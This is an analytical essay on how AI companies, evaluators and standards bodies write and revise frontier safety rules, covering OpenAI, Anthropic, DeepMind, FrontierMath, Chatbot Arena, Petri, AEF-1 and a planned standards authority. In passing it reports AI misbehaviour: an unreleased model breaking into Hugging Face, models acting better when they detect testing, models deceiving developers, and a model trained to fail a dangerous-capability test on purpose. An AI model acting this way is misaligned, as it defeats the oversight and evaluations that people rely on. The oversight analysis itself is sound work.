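OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, one day before the models o3 and o4-mini. The framework tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new to be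 included, and its harm must be immediate or irreversible.

Persuasion failed that test, so OpenAI dropped it from the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer treat mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI planned to handle it through its usage rules, for example by restricting political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the critic thezvi found this unconvincing. The old Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and it is hard to see why that would not be a severe harm.

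Still, there is little sign that OpenAI dropped the persuasion category to get o3 released. It had rated earlier models, including o1 and GPT-4.5, as medium in that category, which allowed their release. A high rating might have become a problem for some later model, but nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI expected such a rating.

Other parts of the revision were improvements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the new version deals much better with the danger of misaligned models used inside the company, but that it seldom specifies how certain OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company had also narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models, and had left this out of its list of changes. A complete list would not have prevented the change, but readers could have learned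 of it without relying on a former employee.

### When a rival's behaviour changes the rule

The most disputed addition in 2025 was OpenAI's statement, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

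There is a reasonable argument for this. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company may prevent very little harm by refusing to provide it. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's system is high-risk and whether its own adjustment matters, and it gains sales if it concludes that it can adjust.

Safeguards could also weaken step by step if several companies adopted the same clause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless company's safeguards block 60% of dangerous requests and two careful companies' safeguards block 95%. The first careful company lowers its figure to 80%, which is still higher than the careless company's. The second then lowers its own to 85%, which is still higher than both rivals'. Both careful companies can say they are more protective than a rival, although each now lets through at least three times as many dangerous requests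 as before. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but only if each company considers how its decision affects the others.

Anthropic's policy had included a similar exception since October 2024. Under version 2.2, the company might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The 2026 rewrite moved this exception from a footnote into the policy's main structure.

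### A threshold that cost OpenAI something

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in the company's framework. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

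Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. The company also began monitoring everything its most capable models wrote during such training, which increased the computing required by about 20%. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at this level, and this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety.

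This is evidence against the view that a company will always rewrite a rule once it becomes expensive, though it is not a clean test. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had not been running the monitoring on that model. OpenAI was under public pressure and had a strong practical reason to improve its security, so it might have paused even without the framework.

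On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the company's newest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical, and the company released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated the model under the existing framework, so OpenAI did not use a new definition to get it below the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for training safety at the end of September.

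Who applies the rules is also in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI in July broke up the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. A company can keep a framework's text the same while changing the number, seniority or independence of the people who interpret it.

In the same month, Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about its own models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that a pause would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. The two companies had different models and thresholds, so nobody can tell from these decisions which was stricter.

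Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had later stopped general releases of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up. This costly choice is evidence of the company's sincerity. It is weaker evidence for the policy, which leaves Anthropic free to pause or resume at any time.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

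Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. It defined "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. The second version appeared on 4 February 2025, a day before Google made Gemini 2.0 generally available. It recommended a level of security for each danger and added a section on models that deceive their developers. It dropped the separate level for models that could acquire resources and keep copies of themselves running.

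Google attributed the revision to what it had learned from applying the first version and from discussions with outside experts. It also warned that one company's security measures would be much less effective if other developers did not take similar ones. The competitor clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are based on similar reasoning.

The third version, in September 2025, mainly made the standard stricter. Google added a critical level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of advanced models.

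OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework only five months earlier. The two companies could read much the same research, so the evidence evidently did not settle the question. One company may have judged the evidence better than the other, but anyone comparing their safety records would have to remember that only one of them counted manipulation.

### Telling learning from self-interest

As people learn more about AI, they will find that some safety rules are too strict, so weakening a rule can improve it. Outsiders need some way to tell when it does.

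A policy revision shortly before a model release is weaker evidence that the release prompted it than it looks. Suppose a company releases a major model every 60 days and revises its policy on random days. Each revision has a 13% chance of falling in the eight days before a release. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and the chance that at least one of eight such revisions falls in those days is about 68%.

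The timing of the revision before Opus 4 was probably not a coincidence, since Opus 4 was the first model to need the rules that were changed. But a company about to apply a rule for the first time is especially likely to find its flaws, so an honest company and a self-interested one would both tend to make changes just before a release.

The reasons are more helpful if they are based on evidence that is newer than the previous version and that others can check. Anthropic justified its longer testing interval partly by a year's experience of running the tests. It justified its exclusion of sophisticated insiders with an argument about which attacks mattered, and did not cite any new evidence that had changed the answer since October 2024.

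Over several revisions, a company that is honestly learning should sometimes adopt rules that burden it more. All three companies have added such rules, including Anthropic's threshold for AI research and Google's for manipulation. In 2026, however, the rules Anthropic tightened were mainly about reports and reviews, while its biggest loosening was to the rules on when it had to stop.

The most useful test would be for the company to judge its next model under both the old and new wording and publish both results. Readers could then see whether the model passed only because of the change and, if so, examine the company's reasons more closely. Anthropic could have done this when it reworded its research threshold in July 2026. A company could instead delay each loosening until after its next major release, unless an outside body agreed that the change was urgent.

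None of these tests can establish a motive. People usually have several reasons for a decision, and the experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that the staff who write a convenient rule may sincerely believe in it. The tests can still show whether a company had the opportunity to favor itself and whether it used the easiest ways to show that it had not done so.

### FrontierMath and the client who owned the questions

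Early access to a benchmark's questions can matter more than control of its rules. Epoch AI launched its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of the benchmark's problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. That day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

Most readers did not notice OpenAI's role until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to it. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted this was a mistake. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

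Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought o3's score was genuine but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

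When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it, and it scored about 10%. The lower score does not show that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model differed from the one announced in December, OpenAI had probably let the earlier model use more computing power, and Epoch used a newer version of the benchmark. But outsiders had waited four months for an independent result, and by then these differences meant it could no longer confirm the original claim.

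Withholding problems later helped OpenAI. Epoch added a harder section, Tier 4, and gave OpenAI the questions and solutions to 28 of its problems while withholding 20. In January 2026 Epoch reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had seen (18%) and 10 of the 20 it had not (50%). A model trained on the solutions should have done better on the 28. Without the withheld problems, OpenAI would have had no convincing way to answer the suspicion that it had trained on the solutions.

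FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, so developers want high scores on it. But a high score on a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may delay the model's release. A developer that knew the questions could train the model to fail them while leaving the dangerous ability largely intact. Such a test needs questions withheld from developers at least as much as FrontierMath does. The steward also has to own those questions, because a client that owns them can ask for them.

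### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popularity. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023, and AI companies soon began quoting its rankings in their announcements.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Their study covered about two million votes, each comparing two models.

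Picking the best of many results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. If chance makes each version's measured score vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points above the true level on average. Singh and colleagues also tested this on the site itself by submitting two identical copies of one model, and the copies' scores differed by 17 points.

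The large companies also received more data. The study estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7% combined. In one experiment, training a model on data from the site raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public for more than a year and that any developer could use it. They argued that choosing the best version is a normal part of making a good product, and that new votes after a release correct any lucky score. They disputed some of the study's figures and said the simulated gains were much larger than the real ones. They also pointed out that the related test used an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so it could not show how much a model would gain from visitors' votes.

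The reply is partly right. If one of Meta's versions really was better, it deserved a higher score, and new votes should gradually remove the effect of luck. But a new model gets most of its publicity in its first few days, before many new votes arrive. The operators' rules on private tests were public, but readers of the rankings could not see how many versions a company had tried.

Another weakness had already appeared with Llama 4, when Meta advertised a second-place ranking for an experimental version that was tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The operators of the rankings said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they tightened the rules.

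Both sides had something to gain. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, a company that sells competing models and had tested private versions on the site. The operators turned the project into a company in April 2025, raised $100 million that May and later began selling evaluations to AI developers. Some of the firms they rank can therefore also be their customers.

A safety test that allowed unlimited private attempts would also let a developer try 27 versions and report the one with the fewest dangerous answers, even if that result was luck. The steward could prevent this by publishing the number of attempts, or by repeating the test with new questions on the version the developer releases. Neither remedy would turn a popularity ranking into a measure of safety, because visitors may prefer a confident or flattering answer to a careful one.

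### The committee that writes Europe's AI standards

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the detailed technical standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may also prove that it meets the law in some other way.

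National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, send experts to the committee. The experts draft the text in working groups and try to reach consensus. The national bodies then collect comments and vote, and larger countries' votes count for more. Consumer groups, trade unions and some other organisations can join the discussions but cannot vote.

Companies have no votes of their own either, but they can pay people to attend years of meetings. *Bias baked in* (January 2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, while 9% came from civil society. The membership may have changed in the almost two years since then.

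The count is a limited measure of influence. It groups large American developers with small European firms and companies that only buy AI, although these may want different rules. A consultant may work for a regulator one month and a developer the next. Some members attend far more meetings or write far more text than others. Corporate Europe Observatory has its own reason to emphasise corporate power, although that does not make its figures wrong.

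The usual defence of involving company experts is that they know how the systems work. A standard for testing accuracy or keeping records could be useless if nobody who had built such a system helped to write it. Excluding companies would also leave too few qualified people to do the work. This is a strong argument for involving company experts, but a weaker one for giving them most of the seats. Public money could pay academics and consumer experts to attend as regularly as company employees do.

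The pressure to finish has made the makeup of the drafting groups more important. The committee missed the Commission's original target date, the end of April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups of experts complete the most delayed drafts, and to publish a standard without a separate final vote if it passed the earlier public stage. These changes should save months, but they also leave fewer people in control of the wording and give opponents one less chance to block a standard.

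The Commission provides a check that company frameworks lack. It can refuse to list a standard it considers inadequate, and the AI Act lets it write its own specifications if the committee fails to produce acceptable ones. Its officials still need enough expertise to recognise a weak clause, just as NIST needed it when the NSA offered Dual_EC.

To show that companies had weakened a European standard, researchers would have to trace particular clauses through the drafts and find out who proposed each change and who objected. Most of those drafts and comments are confidential. A public record of proposed changes, with each author's employer, would let researchers study what company experts proposed as well as how many seats they held.

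## Outside stewards for AI: Petri, AEF-1 and the planned standards authority

In 2026, AI developers and evaluators began to move control of some safety standards away from individual companies. Anthropic handed development of its audit tool, Petri, to a nonprofit. Evaluators started using AEF-1, a standard they had written for their own independence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a joint standards authority. People with a stake in the results still have some control over all three.

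### How Petri tests a model

Petri's auditor model acts out a situation for the model under test, called the target, and a judge model scores the target for deception, help with harmful requests and other bad behaviour. For example, the auditor might play a manager who asks for a cheerful product description that hides a known fault. If the target hesitates, the auditor can insist or offer an excuse.

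Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models tend to sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a third version and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose other evaluation tools include Inspect and Scout.

Petri can favour one developer without anyone falsifying a result. A model that rarely lies but often flatters its users will look good if most of the scenarios test whether it lies. The scoring rule also matters, as an example with invented figures shows.

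| | Flatters the user | Helps with a harmful request | Score with equal weights | Score if harmful help counts five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 2% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Model B | 4% | 5% | 4.5% | 4.8% |

A lower score is better, so model B wins with equal weights and model A wins if harmful help counts for more. Both weightings are defensible, but a steward that has already seen the results can pick the one that suits it. Publishing the weights before the test would prevent this.

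The choice of judge is harder to check. A judge from the same family as the target may share its blind spots. If their developer trained both to treat a certain kind of flattery as politeness, the judge won't mark the target down for it. Because Petri is open source, outsiders can repeat a test with judges from several developers and see whether the ranking changes, whoever the steward is. But openness also lets a developer train a model on the published scenarios until it scores well.

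Making the tests more realistic can also distort a comparison. AI models can often detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. Dish, an add-on to the third version, can run the test with the instructions and supporting software from the model's real product. A developer has these for its own models but may not have them for a rival's. If it tests its own model realistically and the rival's in an artificial setting, the rival's model may look safer than it is, and the developer could get the worse score because it tested its own model more carefully.

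The third version also lets users change the auditor and the target separately. This is useful for research, but two companies could each publish a "Petri score" from tests with different scenarios, judges and weights. Petri could serve as a safety standard only if somebody fixed these choices and could stop others from using the name for an altered test.

### What Anthropic gave Meridian

Anthropic compares the handover to its gift of the Model Context Protocol. The handover seems to go further in one respect, because Meridian now leads the work on Petri, whereas Anthropic's employees still lead the work on the protocol. But in the announcement, Anthropic promises to transfer only Petri's development, not its name or repository. If Anthropic still owned the name, it could object to Meridian using it for a version whose judge graded Claude more harshly, much as Synadia used the NATS trademark.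 The announcement also doesn't cover who funds Meridian or appoints its board.

Anthropic also gave up fairly little by handing Petri to Meridian. Petri produces scores, and a bad score does not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay a release. Anthropic can still choose which scenarios to run on Claude and which results to publish. The handover makes it harder for Anthropic to change the tool to suit itself, which matters when a government institute relies on it, but Meridian has no say in whether Claude is safe enough to release.

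### A standard that evaluators wrote for themselves

AEF-1 applies to the people who run the tests. The nonprofit Transluce says on its website's *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. SecureBio, a Forum member that tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, says it helped to develop AEF-1 and has adopted it. SecureBio has assessed several models before release, including GPT-5.5. METR and Transluce were also early adopters of AEF-1, so some of the organisations it applies to helped to write it.

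In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes several of AEF-1's provisions and argues that they are full of loopholes. AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A checklist includes more specific questions, such as whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The evaluator must also disclose any shares that a competitor holds in it.

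The AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* as an open letter on 18 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. The Forum asks that no frontier developer own or govern these evaluators, or do other significant business with them. It also asks that evaluators accept no payment that depends on their findings, have full editorial control, and be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers.

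The letter would let a company redact a report only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and would give it a limited time to do so. These categories are so broad that Anthropic could have described its redactions of METR's autumn assessment as protecting its intellectual property, public safety or both.

### Recent jobs and job offers

AEF-1's question about employment covers only jobs held during the evaluation. Someone who left the company a month earlier, has just finished consulting for it, or is waiting for a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman notes that the scientific journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

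Bak-Coleman's most striking example comes from METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist recorded that nobody on the evaluation also worked for the company. That answer was correct, and his source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures. The employment question did not require METR to disclose the talks, though AEF-1's general disclosure rule arguably did. The question needs rewording, but the example does not show that METR hid anything.

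Disclosure may still have been too weak a remedy. The studies of job moves found that credit analysts inflated their ratings of companies they were about to join, so an evaluator who is discussing a job with a company should probably not evaluate that company.

Another of his examples counts more heavily against METR. An employee who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. The employee had written publicly about the move, but a 48-month rule would have required METR to include it in the checklist.

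Bak-Coleman also found a case at Transluce. A researcher had consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on how AI models, including GPT-4o, behave towards people with mental health problems. Former insiders often know best where a model's weaknesses are, so banning them would make evaluations worse. Asking evaluators about their ties over the past few years would take very little effort.

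### Relatives and rivals

Bak-Coleman invents a case to show how much the checklist could miss. An employee leaves an AI company to found an evaluation organisation, after giving his shares to his sister, who stays at the company. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the new organisation. While the brother is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

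He is right that the checklist should ask about them, but AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts surely covers a sister's shares, so an honest evaluator would disclose them. A careless evaluator might not think of it, and a dishonest one could later point out that nobody had asked. Specific questions remove that excuse. They are also useful because, as Moore and colleagues found, people underestimate how much a tie has influenced them.

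AEF-1's rule on who may control an evaluator applies only to the company under evaluation. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and vice versa. An evaluator controlled by a rival might be too harsh. But if each company controlled the other's evaluator, both evaluators might be lenient, since a harsh report would invite one in return.

The nearest real case is much milder than the arrangement AEF-1 would permit. It involves Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would assess OpenAI from inside. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them.

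The Forum's September letter partly closes this gap, because it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier developer, including a rival of the one under evaluation. It would probably still allow a small shareholding, such as an early investment. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let guideline panellists with a stake in a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluation team could similarly let a member with ties to a rival run tests but not decide on the conclusions.

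### Access and donors

Evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Suppose an evaluator divides its work equally among four developers, and an honest but harsh report cuts the chance that one of them will grant it access again from 90% to 50%. The evaluator then loses a tenth of its future work on average, even if charities pay all its bills. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this conflict. No disclosure rule could do much about it, because every evaluator that needs a developer's permission has the same conflict.

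In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and calls for funding that would continue if companies did retaliate. But a company can still choose a different evaluator next time and give another reason. Duflo and colleagues removed companies' choice of auditor in Gujarat by assigning auditors at random. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund AI evaluators, because safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors that companies select. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes also test some models, but it describes most of the field.

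Donors also tie the evaluators to AI companies, though less directly. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the funders and staff of the Forum's twelve member organisations. He found that many of the organisations get money from charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on the dangers of AI. Some of the billionaires behind these charities have also invested in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators.

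Suppose a donor owns $2 billion of shares in a developer and gives an evaluator $10 million. If a favourable report raised the value of the shares by half a percent, the donor would gain $10 million, as much as the gift. Some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, which removes the personal gain. But if the charity keeps the shares, its future budget still depends on the developer's success, so an evaluator that relies on the charity for funding has an indirect stake.

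There is no direct evidence that this tie has changed an evaluation. The study of drug trials by Lundh and colleagues covered companies sponsoring research on their own products, and the link through a donor and a charity is much weaker. Many of these donors also give because they fear AI, which could make the evaluators they choose stricter. METR's summer review of Anthropic found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its threshold, which an evaluator trying to please an investor would be unlikely to report.

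Bak-Coleman responds to this kind of defence by arguing that public trust depends on structure as well as conduct. He points to METR's own policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". That is a good test, and a list of each evaluator's main donors and their holdings in AI companies would help outsiders apply it.

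People involved in the Forum responded to his first post, of 28 November, by pointing him to AEF-1. He published his criticisms of AEF-1 on 3 December, so they have had little time to reply. He unfairly contrasts AEF-1's 19 pages with the single page that medical journals use for conflicts of interest, since AEF-1 also covers other matters, such as how much access an evaluator needs. His complaint about its 39 references is stronger. He objects that nearly all of them are about AI and about a third are to its authors' own work, although medicine has decades of experience with conflict-of-interest rules.

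AEF-1 is strict about control by the developer under evaluation, which evaluators have good reason to resist, but looser about past jobs, job offers and donors, where stricter rules would burden the evaluators themselves. This may reflect the danger its drafters met most often, but one would also expect a group with a stake in the standard to write it this way. A few drafters from outside the field, such as a medical journal editor, could have spotted the missing questions quickly.

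### From Hassabis's proposal to an industry plan

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful steward on 14 July 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the United States would lead the body and AI companies would fund it. It would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. Hassabis modelled it on FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulator, so the government would supervise it.

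Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared Hassabis's plan with what his two main rivals wanted. Under his plan, reviews would start as voluntary and could later become a condition of selling in the American market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three wanted government to play an important part.

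The White House considered a body run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had advised President Trump against the idea. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the order stalled because it had too little support inside the administration.

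On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. These details come from unnamed sources, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had publicly confirmed the joint work on 15 September.

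A Chinese report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes four main functions in the plan. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into definite practices, and decide who is qualified to audit a model or a developer.

| | FINRA | The Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
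|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | The SEC can reject most rules and remove officials | None |
| Who has to join | Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public | Undecided |
| Who pays | More than 3,000 member firms | Probably AI companies, as Hassabis proposed |
| Who leads it | A board with a majority from outside the industry | A working group is considering candidates |
| Who inspects or tests | FINRA's own examiners | Undecided |
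| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |

Without an equivalent of the SEC's role, the comparison with FINRA is much weaker. It is weaker still if AI developers can leave the Authority and keep selling their models, because the Authority could then enforce only what its members were willing to accept.

Funding adds to the difficulty. If the three founders shared the cost equally, each could remove a third of the budget by leaving. They could reduce this risk by paying nonrefundable fees several years in advance.

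### What the Authority's founders have not decided

The working group has not settled whether the Authority would run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but 李 reports that some members of the group doubt it has enough resources. In July, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent head after its director left.

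An Authority that tested models, wrote the standards and approved rival auditors would have the same conflict that Underwriters Laboratories had before it split up. It could also refuse to approve a competitor. Leaving the tests to CAISI and outside auditors would avoid both problems, if CAISI gets more staff.

The Authority would also decide which models are advanced enough to need an evaluation. Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably not be in the first round, but could come under the rules later if their models became capable enough. They would avoid the cost at first, but might have no say over a threshold that the founders could later apply to them.

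Converting voluntary promises into a common standard will expose disagreements among the founders. Google's framework has a critical level for harmful manipulation, for example, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. If each founder has a veto, the Authority can adopt a rule on manipulation only if OpenAI changes its position. The standard might end up containing only what all three companies already accept. It would still be useful for comparing them but would add little to their present obligations.

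The choice of leaders also raises conflicts of interest. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan was a partner at a venture capital firm before advising the White House on AI until June 2026. He would know the administration well, which could help if the companies still hope for government backing later.

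According to 李, the possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The working group had not contacted everyone on its list, and some may no longer be under consideration. Few people know more about testing frontier models than Barnes and Christiano. But Barnes could be advising on which auditors qualify while METR is seeking approval, and Christiano has a duty to the foundation of a company that the Authority would judge. Both could give technical advice and recuse themselves from decisions about METR or OpenAI.

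### The objections of capture and exclusion

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers on 13 September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs limits and said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere would compete with the Authority's founders, so Gomez has a commercial reason to object, but so does anyone whom unfair rules would exclude.

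Small developers have reason to worry even if the rules are fair. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process. If certification cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 20% from one earning $100 million. The Authority could limit this burden by charging according to revenue and by applying the most expensive tests only to the most capable models.

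Capture could also have the opposite effect and make the rules too weak, and an industry body could suffer from both problems at once. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from an advocacy group, accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but argues that those who may gain from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. It calls for mandatory standards that a government authority ultimately sets.

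The US Supreme Court's decisions in Hydrolevel and Allied Tube allow a company to sue when competitors misuse a private standards body against it. This remedy is slow, as Hydrolevel found, and it does not protect the public from a standard that is too lenient, because a weak limit may not harm any competitor.

李 reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person said that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new body. The Authority's founders could answer this by explaining what it could do that the Forum cannot.

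### The case for going ahead

The companies can reasonably argue that without their plan there would have been no common standard. After the executive order stalled, the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to 李. The public could not scrutinise the government's own testing rules either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework in August without releasing it.

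Hassabis argued that the body would need a great deal of money, mostly from industry, to attract excellent technical staff and pay for computing power. That need is hard to dispute, since a single large test can require thousands of runs of an expensive model. But a compulsory fee paid by industry to a public body would also provide the money.

A common standard could also help companies that want to be careful. A developer that delays a release alone may lose customers to a rival, as the models of competition predict, but it would lose fewer if its rivals had to delay too. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing on 12 September, so the plan was not just a hasty response to the public reaction that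 month. But a standard that covers only these three companies would give them limited protection, because Meta, xAI and Chinese developers could still release sooner.

### The position in December 2026

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, according to Duball. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that relies on internal controls and independent audits. Meta and Nvidia signed even though their chief executives, 李 reports, had helped to stop the earlier plan for a public-private body. The two companies may find a voluntary promise easier to accept than a new regulator.

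The commitment keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation. Writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, Londono (2026) calls the commitment a positive step in many ways but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). One practical question is who counts as an independent auditor. Huo (2026) reports doubts about both the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*).

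The Authority could answer that question by approving auditors, and AEF-1 is an obvious starting point. But if it adopted this voluntary checklist unchanged, the checklist's gap would carry over into the rules for entering the profession. An auditor waiting for a job offer from a developer could then be officially qualified to judge that developer's models.

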